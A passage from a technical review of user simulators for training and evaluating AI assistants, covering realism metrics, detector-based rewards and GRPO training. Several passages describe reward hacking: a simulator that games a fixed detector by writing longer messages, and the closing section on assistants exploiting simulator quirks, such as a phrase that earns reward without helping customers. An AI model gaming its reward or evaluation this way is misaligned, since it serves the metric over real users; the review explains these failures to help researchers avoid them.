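Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with a log-probability reward doing worse than both of their judge-based rewards. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Turing-RL used a judge with 397 billion parameters, capped its reward and began from a fine-tuned model. It was also compared with a version of the log-probability method that left out the part of the objective that trains the model directly on real replies. Judge-based rewards can therefore work, but training with a weak judge and without such precautions can make a simulator worse than no training.

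A dedicated detector can also replace the judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to tell real users' messages from simulated ones and rewards the simulator for fooling it. With a fixed detector, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so a trick stops working once the detector has learned to recognize it.

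The simulator also earns a reward for conveying everything the user wants. Because it could earn this reward by copying its instructions into the first message, it sees only a general description of what the user wants, while the judge has a detailed list.

### Limits of the logs and of small models

A fine-tuned simulator imitates the people in its training logs. The English part of WildChat covers users from 192 countries, but *Flipping the Dialogue* models them as one general audience and notes that some groups, such as non-native speakers, may phrase requests differently. Naous and colleagues kept only English conversations, which removed nearly half of the non-toxic ones in their data. Wu and colleagues couldn't build individual profiles from WildChat because it doesn't identify users precisely enough. People chatting with a general assistant may also behave differently from airline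 customers who have a booking and money at stake.

Users' behavior also depends on the assistant they are talking to. The million-conversation version of WildChat dates from 2024, so its users were responding to the ChatGPT models of that time. A simulator trained on it can learn how people react to those models' mistakes, but not how they react to an agent that works for an hour or makes a purchase on its own. This is another case of the overlap problem, in which a simulator can reply to an unfamiliar action but has no human data to base the reply on.

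Fine-tuned simulators also make mistakes because most of them are small. Gul and colleagues found that they often copy the intent word for word, repeat earlier messages or start writing as the assistant. UserLM-8b needed extra filters on its output for the math and programming tasks. In the airline example, such a simulator may write like a real customer but fail to account for the €60 limit.

Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it avoided these errors, conveyed at least 80% of the user's requirements, ended on its own and got past at least one of three detectors. The best earlier simulator produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, and their own, UserLM-2.0, did so 46.2% of the time. More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations still failed, even though getting past one detector out of three is a lenient standard. Prompted assistants instead had trouble sounding natural.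 GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, followed its instructions well, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as natural.

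## Checking a simulator against real user behavior

Suppose every simulated customer of the airline accepts the €85 fee, in messages that nobody could tell from a real person's. This simulator would pass a detection test, but a developer couldn't use it to test how the assistant handles a refusal. Checking whether a simulator is realistic involves four separate questions, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

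| Question | Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do single turns look human? | Compare each simulated reply with the real one, or train a detector to tell them apart | Every customer accepts the fee, although many real ones refuse |
| Does the spread of behavior match? | Compare how often each kind of behavior occurs | The right share of customers complain, but they do so however well the assistant performs |
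| Does the simulator react as people do when the system changes? | Run it with an unfamiliar system that people have also used | Slow answers and wrong prices both cause complaints, but slow answers cause too many, so a fast, careless assistant beats a slow, accurate one |
| Does it rank systems as people do? | Have people and the simulator score the same systems | The order is right, but every success rate is 20 points too high |

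### Single turns

*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) tested three early statistical simulators on 697 recorded travel bookings. Each simulator was given the start of a real dialogue, and its next turn was compared with the caller's. *Precision* is the share of the simulator's acts that the caller also produced, and *recall* is the share of the caller's acts that the simulator produced. Suppose the caller says "No, from Boston," which contains two acts, a denial and a departure city, and the simulator gives a departure city, a destination and a date. Only the departure city matches, so precision is 33% and recall is 50%.

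The bigram model had a precision of 18% and a recall of 22% on dialogues held back from training. Pietquin's model, which takes the user's goal into account, had a precision of 40% and a recall of 33%. Nobody knows how high a realistic simulator should score, because two callers in the same situation may answer differently. Scoring simulators by how often they match real users' responses can favor the less realistic one. If 70% of customers accept an offer and 30% refuse, a simulator that accepts 70% of the time matches the real customer in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of cases, while a simulator that always accepts matches in 70%.

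A detector avoids this problem because it doesn't require the simulator to give the same answer as a particular person. For *ConvApparel*, Google Research trained one to distinguish 4,146 shopping conversations with people from 3,549 with simulated users. The simulated users came from a prompted model, a model that also received three similar real conversations as examples at every turn, and a fine-tuned model. The detector was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human.

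Such a low score is hard to interpret. A simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so a simulator can score badly because of verbal habits that make little difference to the assistant. All three simulators also scored close to zero, so the scores can't be used to tell which is best. Google Research learned more by training detectors on one simulator at a time. A detector trained on the prompted simulator classified 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human, while a detector trained on the fine-tuned simulator correctly identified 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations as simulated. The fine-tuned simulator therefore seems to have fewer obvious faults.

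### The spread of behavior

Schatzmann and colleagues also had each simulator hold 150 dialogues and compared the length, style and success of these dialogues with those of the recorded ones. The recordings came from four booking systems, and callers behaved somewhat differently with each, so the target was the range across all four.

Pietquin's model came within two turns of the real average dialogue length, but its dialogues varied too little. A simulator could match the average just by hanging up after that many turns in every dialogue. The simulated callers reached their goals more often than real callers but took longer. Schatzmann and colleagues suggest that real callers may hang up when progress is slow, or may be a mixture of a few quick experts and many struggling novices.

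Statistics like these cover only the behavior that a researcher has thought of counting. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, let an algorithm find the kinds of behavior instead:

1. They take 5,000 real WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, with a summary of each user's goal. A simulator pursues the same goals in new conversations with an assistant.
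2. A language model describes the user's behavior in every conversation. The description covers how the user makes requests, responds, gives background and writes, and which dialogue acts the user performs.
3. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated users together into 500 groups, each representing one kind of behavior.

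Let P(c) be the share of real users in cluster *c*, and Q(c) the share of simulated users. Two *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences* measure the gap:

Forward KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

Backward KL = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)]

Suppose 50% of real customers answer the assistant's questions fully, 30% answer partly and 20% ignore them, while the simulated shares are 80%, 19% and 1%. The three terms of the forward divergence are −0.24, 0.14 and 0.60, which add up to 0.50. Those of the backward divergence are 0.38, −0.09 and −0.03, which add up to 0.26. Customers who ignore questions are almost missing from the simulation. They contribute the largest term to the forward figure but barely affect the backward one, which weights each behavior by how often the simulator produces it. A high backward figure points to behavior that is common in the simulator but rare among people.

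The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* combines both kinds of error by comparing P and Q with their average. Mehri and colleagues calculated all three measures for 24 simulators. The table gives the JS divergence for some of them, and lower figures are better.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
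| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion (fine-tuned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (the furthest from real users) | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Two groups of real users differ from each other by about as much as chance alone would produce, which is a JS divergence of about 0.025 with 5,000 conversations per group and 500 clusters. The best simulators differ from real users about nine times as much on coding and over twenty times as much on writing.

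For most simulators, the forward and backward figures are nearly equal, which means the simulators both miss real behavior and add behavior that real users don't show. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions, but it missed terse, businesslike and commanding users and added too much enthusiasm, thanks and small talk. Larger models weren't always better. In a preliminary test on writing, Qwen3.5-4B came closer to real users before its assistant training than after it. Such a comparison is needed to test whether assistant training makes models worse at playing users, but this one covers only one small model.

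The clusters seem to represent real differences. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The ranking of simulators hardly changed when the number of clusters varied from 50 to 2,000.

The size of the gap is less certain than the ranking. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen3.5 model. Real people might also have behaved differently with the Qwen model, and the human baseline doesn't test for this because both human groups used ChatGPT. The reported KL divergences also can't be compared with the 0.50 and 0.26 in the example. A JS divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the reported KL divergences are 0.261 and 0.265, which would limit the JS divergence to about 0.13, but it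 is reported as 0.248. The smoothing that Mehri and colleagues applied to avoid dividing by zero probably lowered the KL figures.

### Reactions to a worse system

A simulator can reproduce how people behaved with one assistant without having learned what they were reacting to. *ConvApparel* tests this with a deliberately poor shopping assistant. Google Research paid 897 people to shop for clothes and assigned about 20% of the tasks to this assistant, which subtly misread requests, interrupted with fun facts and searched a degraded index. The share of ratings that mentioned frustration rose from 6% to 16% with this assistant, and the share that mentioned satisfaction fell from 38% to 23%.

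Google Research then limited the two simulators that used real conversations to conversations with the good assistant, and had both simulators talk to the bad one. It compared them with people by the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of people but only 20% of simulated users finish within three turns, the statistic is at least 0.4. The last column compares two groups of people using the good assistant.

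| | Prompted | Real examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | People vs. people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stating preferences | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on 9 of 11 measures, and the simulator given real examples was closer on 10. Both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. This is good evidence that a simulator can learn something from real conversations about how users react, even to an assistant those users had never used.

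It is hard to tell how much a simulator learns from conversations with a bad assistant. A fine-tuned simulator whose training data included the bad assistant was further from people on 8 of the 11 measures than one that had never encountered it. More relevant data shouldn't have made the simulator worse, so chance differences between training runs may be large. A simulator can also match people's behavior with the bad assistant without reacting to it. For example, if people's complaint rate rises from 10% to 40% with the bad assistant, a simulator that always complains 40% of the time matches the second figure. Developers should therefore compare the changes in behavior as well as the final levels.

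Frustration is also hard to measure from a transcript. A judge model's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the frustration that users reported. People reading the same transcripts did no better, at 0.12, although their ratings correlated much more strongly with the judge's (0.49). The judge can therefore show whether simulated users *look* as frustrated as real ones, but it may miss annoyance that users don't express in the text.

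### Ranking systems

A developer choosing between two assistants mainly needs a simulator to rate higher the one that people would prefer. *SimulatorArena* tests this with 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on math problems or documents and rated them. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the human ratings on both tasks. This agreement is useful, but the simulators could still reverse many human preferences, especially between assistants of similar quality. The benchmark then compares 18 assistants using only the best simulator for each task. Those results depend on the simulator agreeing with people equally well about every assistant, including any that differ from the ones people rated.

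*Tester-based evaluation* reduces the need for human ratings by using systems whose quality ranking the researcher already knows. In *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023) weakened a booking assistant by shortening its memory of the conversation, removing keywords from its searches, or training it on less data. Each method produced a mildly and a severely weakened version. A simulator then talked to the original and both weakened versions with the same goal, and scored a point if it rated them in the expected order. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

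| | Shorter memory | Worse search | Less training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 41% | 43% |
| MetaSim, which looks up similar past dialogues | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| Agenda-based simulator | 17% | 17% | 19% |

People got the whole order right less than half the time, since a single conversation with each version is a noisy comparison. Their average ratings were more informative, with satisfaction falling from 3.54 out of 5 to 3.07 and then 2.32 as memory got shorter. But the two versions with worse search received almost identical ratings of 3.26 and 3.24, although one solved 25% of users' problems and the other 13%. Users don't always rate a version lower when it is worse by design, so the expected order needs to be checked with people at least once. MetaSim's success didn't extend to movie recommendations or Chinese customer service, where it scored between 17% and 21%.

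*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared how realistic four programs that simulate clicks on search results are with how well they rank search engines. Zerhoudi measured realism by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a random real session a higher human-likeness score than a random simulated one. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't tell them apart. Zerhoudi also used each program to rank ten artificial search engines and compared the ranking with one based on labels of which documents are relevant.

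On search logs from AOL, two of the programs were about equally easy to detect, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92. One put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of search engines in the right order, while the other got 24 right, about as many as expected by chance. The second program chose results by their position on the page and ignored content, so its clicks contained no information about search quality. On another collection, the program hardest to detect (AUC 0.58) got 40 pairs right, and the easiest (0.80) got 44.

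Across all 48 runs, the detector's score had a correlation of only 0.09 with ranking ability. The difference between real and simulated users in how far down the page they clicked had a stronger correlation, −0.43. This correlation is less certain than it would be with 48 independent runs, because the runs came from only four programs on two collections. The reference order also came from relevance labels rather than users, and the three better programs probably used the same labels to decide what to click, which would help them agree with it. But even without the correlation, the position-based program shows that realistic-looking behavior can produce a useless ranking.

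### When two tests disagree

By Mehri and colleagues' measure, UserLM-8b is closer to real users on writing than any other simulator they tested, and humanlm-opinion, a version of HumanLM, nearly ties for first place on coding. But in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, they score only 62.0 and 46.9 out of 100 on the User-Sim Index, which combines behavior, task success and ratings. The best simulator scores 76.0, and people score 92.7 when compared with each other.

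Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. Mehri and colleagues gave the simulators a general goal for an open-ended chat, the kind UserLM-8b learned to pursue. The User-Sim Index uses τ-bench, where a simulated customer has to remember names, order numbers and conditions, and reveal them at suitable moments. UserLM-8b's messages contained an average of 4.8 strings that looked like identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people. On the index's information-sharing part, UserLM-8b scored 51, humanlm-opinion 20 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 89. The customer-service agent also succeeded less often with either fine-tuned simulator than with people, which the paper attributes to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

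The measures also detect different errors. The clusters are based on descriptions of user behavior, so they may not reveal that a customer gave the wrong order number. The User-Sim Index can detect such errors through the agent's success rate, but its behavior scores compare averages. If half of all customers write 2 words per message and the other half write 38, a simulator that always writes 20 matches the average even though no customer writes messages of that length.

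UserLM-8b had another advantage in the comparison by Mehri and colleagues, because it was trained on WildChat, the source of their test conversations. They warn that some of those conversations may have been in its training data. The goal summaries also came from the dataset prepared for *Flipping the Dialogue*, so their style matched its training data too. Mehri and colleagues report no such overlap for humanlm-opinion, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

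The User-Sim Index is more relevant for the airline's assistant because the airline's customers also have bookings and fixed conditions. UserLM-8b remains a promising choice for testing a writing assistant, but its lead needs confirming on conversations outside WildChat.

### A procedure for checking a simulator

A developer can combine these tests in four steps:

1. **Separate the human data for tuning and checking.** The split should be by person, because someone who appears in both sets makes the simulator look better than it is. It also helps to check measures that played no part in the tuning. When *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used its findings to write a more realistic prompt for GPT-5-mini, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the error in the agent's success rate rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the overall index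 fell from 70.9 to 64.6.
2. **Compare people with people.** The developer splits the human data for checking into two groups and calculates every measure between them. The simulator's results should use samples of the same size, since small samples look more different by chance. If people used several versions of the assistant, the comparison should also cover how their behavior changed between versions.
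3. **Report results for each user group.** Suppose 20% of frequent flyers and 60% of other customers need the fare rules explained, and the groups are equally large. A simulator in which 40% of both groups need an explanation matches the overall rate exactly and is wrong about everyone.
4. **Confirm the ranking with a small human study.** People should try the leading assistants on a selection of easy and hard tasks from every area the simulator covers. With 100 conversations per assistant and success rates around 65%, the margin of error for the difference is about 13 points, so a study of this size can confirm only a large lead. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 700 conversations per assistant. If the simulator is for training, the study should instead test an assistant trained with it, as Suh and colleagues did.

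## Training assistants by reinforcement learning with simulated users

A simulator built for training is useful if the assistants trained with it do well with real people. How well they do depends on how the simulated users behave and how the training algorithm uses the conversations to update them.

### The training loop

Most recent projects use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. One training step works like this:

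1. The program samples a batch of user goals. Suh and colleagues took 64 at a time from WildChat.
2. For each goal, the current assistant and the simulator hold several conversations. With five per goal, that makes 320 rollouts.
3. A checking program or a judge model gives each rollout a reward R.
4. The program computes each rollout's *advantage*, which compares its reward with those of the other rollouts for the same goal:

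   A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
5. The update makes the replies in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The assistant is trained only on its own words, though the user's turns stay in the history.

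Suppose the airline's assistant has five conversations with the same customer. Four end in a correct booking and earn 17, 16, 16 and 15 points. The fifth ends after five replies without a booking and earns −5. The mean is 11.8 and the standard deviation is 8.4, so the advantages are 0.62, 0.50, 0.50, 0.38 and −1.99. This update mostly discourages whatever the assistant did in the failed conversation. If the fifth conversation had earned 16, the advantages would be 1.58, 0, 0, −1.58 and 0, and the update would favor shorter conversations. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from that customer's goal.

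The comparison is fair only if the simulated customers in a group are alike, so Suh and colleagues gave all five the same persona. With different personas, a good reply to an impatient customer could get a lower advantage than a poor reply to a patient one.

GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. In this experiment, it stopped reinforcing a word in a successful rollout once the word's probability had risen by 20%. A full training run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 conversations, and used eight GPUs for three days. Two GPUs trained the assistant, and the other six ran the simulator and the two judge models.

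### Deciding what to reward

Basic GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same advantage, so a good question about the customer's budget counts as a mistake if the assistant later books the wrong flight.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply separately by simulating how the conversation might continue. After a candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and talks with the assistant for a few more turns. The reply's reward is the average score of several conversations simulated this way. The score combines the quality of the result (such as whether the code passes its tests), a penalty for length, and a judge model's rating of how interactive the assistant was.

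In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code with several steps the user didn't request, and another asks what the user wants. A judge that saw only the replies preferred the code, but the question was favored when the comparison looked two turns ahead.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, using two older alternatives to GRPO, and had 201 people write documents with either the trained or the untrained model. People using the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and finished in 10.4% less time. The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification of 28% of clear questions, up from 10%, and 53% of ambiguous ones, up from 16%.

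*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight environments, including travel booking, persuasion and guessing games. A language model plays the user, but in most environments fixed rules determine the reward, which arrives in pieces as the assistant makes progress. Rewarding each turn only for its own progress made training collapse, because many useful questions earn no immediate reward. Giving all turns the same credit worked better. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter assistant averaged 0.565 across the environments when the conversation's score gave more weight to early progress than to late progress, and 0.508 when the score was the sum of the rewards. Two other ways of dividing credit between turns, with the same emphasis on early progress, averaged 0.534 and 0.554.

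Fixed rules are harder to exploit than a judge model, but they need a task with a definite result, so developers training writing assistants usually have to rely on judges. Naous and colleagues instead took the reward from the simulated user itself. Their assistants did as well as, or slightly better than, those trained with an external judge, and training took less than half the computation. However, the simulated user's errors then affect both the conversation and the score.

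All these projects keep the simulator fixed while the assistant changes, so conversations can drift away from the simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the improved assistant, although this brings back the cost of recruiting people. A cheaper option is to start in the middle of a real conversation and simulate only a few turns. This gives the simulator's errors less time to build up, but the assistant can't learn strategies that take more turns to work.

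### Changing only the simulator

Projects differ in their models, tasks and rewards as well as their simulators, so it is usually hard to tell how much of an assistant's improvement comes from the simulator. Suh and colleagues kept the tasks and rewards the same, started each run from the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, and built all the main simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three simulators were role-playing models. The first wrote every user message, the second started with a real user's opening message, and the third did the same but also drew a persona at random, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was fine-tuned on WildChat and also started from real openings.

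Each assistant was tested on WildBench, where it wrote the next reply in 1,024 real conversations. Three judge models not used in training checked each reply against about 11 requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of them. The last two columns of the table show how many points, on a scale from 0 to 100, each assistant gained over the untrained one when talking to simulated users.

| Simulator used for training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met | Gain with the same simulator | Gain with an unseen fine-tuned simulator |
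|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, writes everything | 55.4% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% | 23.5 | 13.6 |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuned, real openings | 68.4% | 61.5% | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| None (single replies to real histories) | 67.9% | 61.0% | – | 19.8 |

A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulator used to train it would have found all four similarly successful. The differences appeared in tests with a simulator fine-tuned on different conversations, most of them with newer assistants. Tests with that simulator may favor the assistant trained with the other fine-tuned simulator, since Suh and colleagues built both simulators in the same way. But this assistant also scored highest with all three role-playing simulators, none of which was used to train it, although its lead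 there was at most one point.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage depended on the task. Compared with the simplest role-playing simulator, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role play and 10.2 in editing. There was no significant difference in math and coding. A good story depends more on what the user wants than the right answer to a math problem does.

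The human study compared the untrained assistant, the one trained with the simplest role-playing simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Each of the 283 participants chose a writing task and saw replies from two of these assistants side by side for at least five turns. They picked the better reply each time, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 57.3% of comparisons against the one trained with role-playing and 58.1% against the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with role-playing won 50.6% against the untrained one, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Because the two assistants shared one conversation, the study shows which replies people prefer, but not what each assistant would have achieved in a conversation of its own.

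### Why the fine-tuned simulator helped

Suh and colleagues blame the predictability of role-playing users, and their results for different conversation lengths support this. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, assistants scored lower as conversations got longer, and scores fell faster for an assistant trained with role-playing users. When tested with a role-playing simulator, both assistants' scores stayed level. The role-playing users' later messages were no harder to answer than their earlier ones, so an assistant trained with them had little practice with difficult follow-ups.

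The human study can't isolate this cause, because the two simulators differed in both their opening messages and their later turns. On WildBench, adding real openings to the role-playing simulator raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, and adding personas raised it by another 1.1. The fine-tuned simulator was a further 3.8 points ahead. Better openings may therefore account for a good part of the difference people noticed.

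Using a larger model helped only the fine-tuned simulator. Increasing its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it from 67.9% to 75.0% against the untrained assistant. The best role-playing simulator gave a win rate of 61.3%, and replacing it with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 60.0% and 63.3%, neither of which was a significant change. A larger model learns more from human data, as its lower perplexity shows. Without that data, it may just write more fluent messages that are no closer to what people write.

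The results in the last row of the table call into question whether training needs simulated users. This assistant was trained by writing single replies to real conversation histories, which the same judges scored. On WildBench it beat every assistant trained with role-playing users and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench gives it an advantage, because the test has the same format as its training and gives no credit for a question that would improve a later reply. In tests with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Nobody compared the two assistants in conversations with people, so a developer who has real conversations should try training on single replies before building a simulator.

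CollabLLM did better with people even though it was trained with role-playing users. Suh and colleagues even adapted its user prompt and one of its judging rubrics. The most likely reason for its success is the difference in rewards. Wu and colleagues rewarded interactivity directly and checked the finished document against a target, while Suh and colleagues relied on general ratings of helpfulness. CollabLLM was also trained on document writing, the kind of task its participants did. A role-playing user may be enough to teach an assistant one specific habit, such as asking before it writes, on a task known in advance. This explanation is still a guess, because the two studies also started from different models and measured preferences differently.

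Suh and colleagues propose judging every simulator by its *downstream utility*, meaning how well an assistant trained with it does with people. This is the right measure for a training simulator, but each evaluation requires a training run and a human study. Easier measures varied in how well they predicted downstream utility. Simulators that matched people's message lengths and their decisions to stop tended to produce better assistants, while matching capitalization and word length had no clear relation to how good the assistant was.

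### Tests with other simulators

Phan and colleagues measured the usefulness of MIMESIS without human participants. They used GRPO to train one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both in UserRL's eight environments, three of which neither agent had trained in. Nine simulators not used in training played the user in these tests. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other agent. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

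This consistency makes it unlikely that the agent had merely adapted to MIMESIS. Its average lead was 3.4 points both with the five general models and with the four purpose-built simulators, so similarity between MIMESIS and other trained simulators doesn't explain the result either. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 came second even with GPT-5.6, a closely related model. But all nine evaluators are language models, and they may share faults that people don't have. Qian and colleagues found that people can also be easier to work with than a simulator. In a game where the assistant guesses what the user is thinking of, their 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 61% of the time with GPT-4o and 78% with people, who offered hints, while GPT-4o usually answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe".

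Phan and colleagues also used MIMESIS's private thoughts to train the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the user's thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the original reply that become more probable when the agent is shown the note. The finished agent never sees the notes or the thoughts. This method raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1.

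### Calibrating the simulator

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason for making the simulator more accurate before training starts. Let δ_t be the average difference between the distributions of people's and the simulator's reactions at turn *t*, in the conversations the assistant has with people. If no single turn can earn or lose more than R_max, the gap between the expected return with people and with the simulator is limited by

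|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ R_max [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ_{H−1}]

where H is the number of turns. Early errors count for more because they affect every later turn. If the error is the same δ at each turn, the bracket equals δH(H + 1)/2, so going from 7 turns to 14 raises it from 28δ to 105δ. This quadratic growth assumes that rewards arrive throughout the conversation. When only the final result counts, as in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit of R_max × Hδ, which merely doubles.

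One method first fine-tunes a simulator on recorded user turns, then freezes it and trains the assistant against it with GRPO. On a document-editing task, an assistant trained with a prompted simulator scored 26.1 for similarity to the target document, below the untrained model's 32.2. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 34.6. On math problems, the assistants trained with the two simulators reached accuracies of 89.3% and 91.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

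Qwen3-235B, rather than people, wrote the recorded users' messages in this experiment, and it also played the user in the final tests. The results therefore show that an assistant does better when its training users resemble its test users. Whether the method reduces the gap with people is still untested.

### When the most realistic user isn't the best

Older evidence suggests that realism can even get in the way of learning. Ai, Tetreault and Litman, in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, worked with a spoken physics tutor and 130 recorded dialogues with 26 students. The policy had to decide after each answer whether to give clear or weak feedback, with the aim of making students more certain. They built three simulated students:

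- The realistic one gave correct or incorrect, and certain or uncertain, answers as often as real students did in the same situation.
- The restricted random one chose among these four kinds of answer with equal probability.
- The fully random one picked any recorded answer, whatever the question.

Each simulated student produced 40,000 dialogues for learning a policy. Ai and colleagues then tested all the policies on the realistic student, which should have favored the policy trained with it. In 500 dialogues, the policy from the restricted random student exceeded the median level of certainty 390 times, compared with 222 for the policy from the realistic student and 192 for the policy from the fully random one. It had the highest count in all four versions of the experiment. Average certainty was higher with this policy in one version and did not differ significantly between policies in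 the other three.

This is probably because the recordings were sparse. About a quarter of the possible situations never occurred in them, so the realistic student rarely led the tutor into those situations. The restricted random student visited more of the situations that mattered in the test. The fully random student also explored, but it answered 90% of questions incorrectly and spent most of its time in long corrections that real students seldom needed. Ai and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test any policy on people.

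*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a simulated customer harder to understand by removing each sentence of its replies with a probability of up to 40% before the agent saw it. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time with complete replies and 41.2% with 40% of sentences missing. Training with 40% of sentences missing did not help, as the resulting agent succeeded 39.2% of the time in that condition. On a set of booking tasks, both agents succeeded about 75% of the time. Similarly, Schatzmann and Young found that a policy trained without recognition errors did better with people than one trained with errors.

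Bao and colleagues trace the problem to how GRPO assigns credit. If a customer's date gets lost, the rollout may fail however well the agent responds, and GRPO then gives every reply in it a negative advantage. In their method, the agent writes down before each turn what it needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The program then compares turns from different rollouts that reached the same situation. When a smaller agent was trained and tested on the booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, it succeeded 76.8% of the time with this method and 72.0% with GRPO. The new method also started from a slightly fine-tuned agent, while GRPO did not. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the gain, because UserRL's method reached only 57.9% from the same fine-tuned start. How useful a simulated user is for training therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

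Exploration is likely to matter more than realism when human data are scarce or when the assistant must handle rare situations. Rare reactions are especially hard to learn from with GRPO. If 1% of customers change their mind halfway through, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least two rollouts in a group of five include such a change, so GRPO can almost never compare two ways of handling it. If 25% of simulated customers change their mind, the chance is 37%. A developer can therefore make rare behavior more common in training, provided that people do sometimes behave that way. The true frequencies still matter when the assistant has to weigh an inconvenience to every customer against a benefit to a few. For example, an assistant trained on customers who change their mind 25% of the time will probably ask everyone for confirmation too often.

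## When the trained system exploits the simulator

An assistant that asks everyone for confirmation has adapted to a kind of customer who exists but is less common than in training. Training can also reward habits that work on no real customer, or that earn a good rating by harming the customer. These last two habits are forms of *simulator exploitation*, in which the system gains reward through behavior that doesn't serve real users.

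### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of the airline's assistant, and each would succeed with exactly 70% of real customers. The simulator's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The version with the highest simulated score will appear to succeed about 80% of the time, or about 75% if there are only 10 versions. Choosing the top scorer favors versions that the simulator overrates, and the winner's error tends to be larger when there are more versions to choose from. If the versions' real success rates also had a standard deviation of 3 points, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average would still be error.

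Policy-gradient training has the same bias, one reply at a time. Suppose the simulated customer reveals its €60 limit whenever the assistant writes "to serve you best", a phrase that real customers ignore. In a group of five conversations, four earn 16 points. In the fifth, the assistant uses the phrase, skips the €85 offer and earns 17. GRPO gives that conversation an advantage of 2 and the others −0.5, so the phrase becomes more common. Asking about the budget would also have earned 17 points, so the reward doesn't favor it over the phrase.

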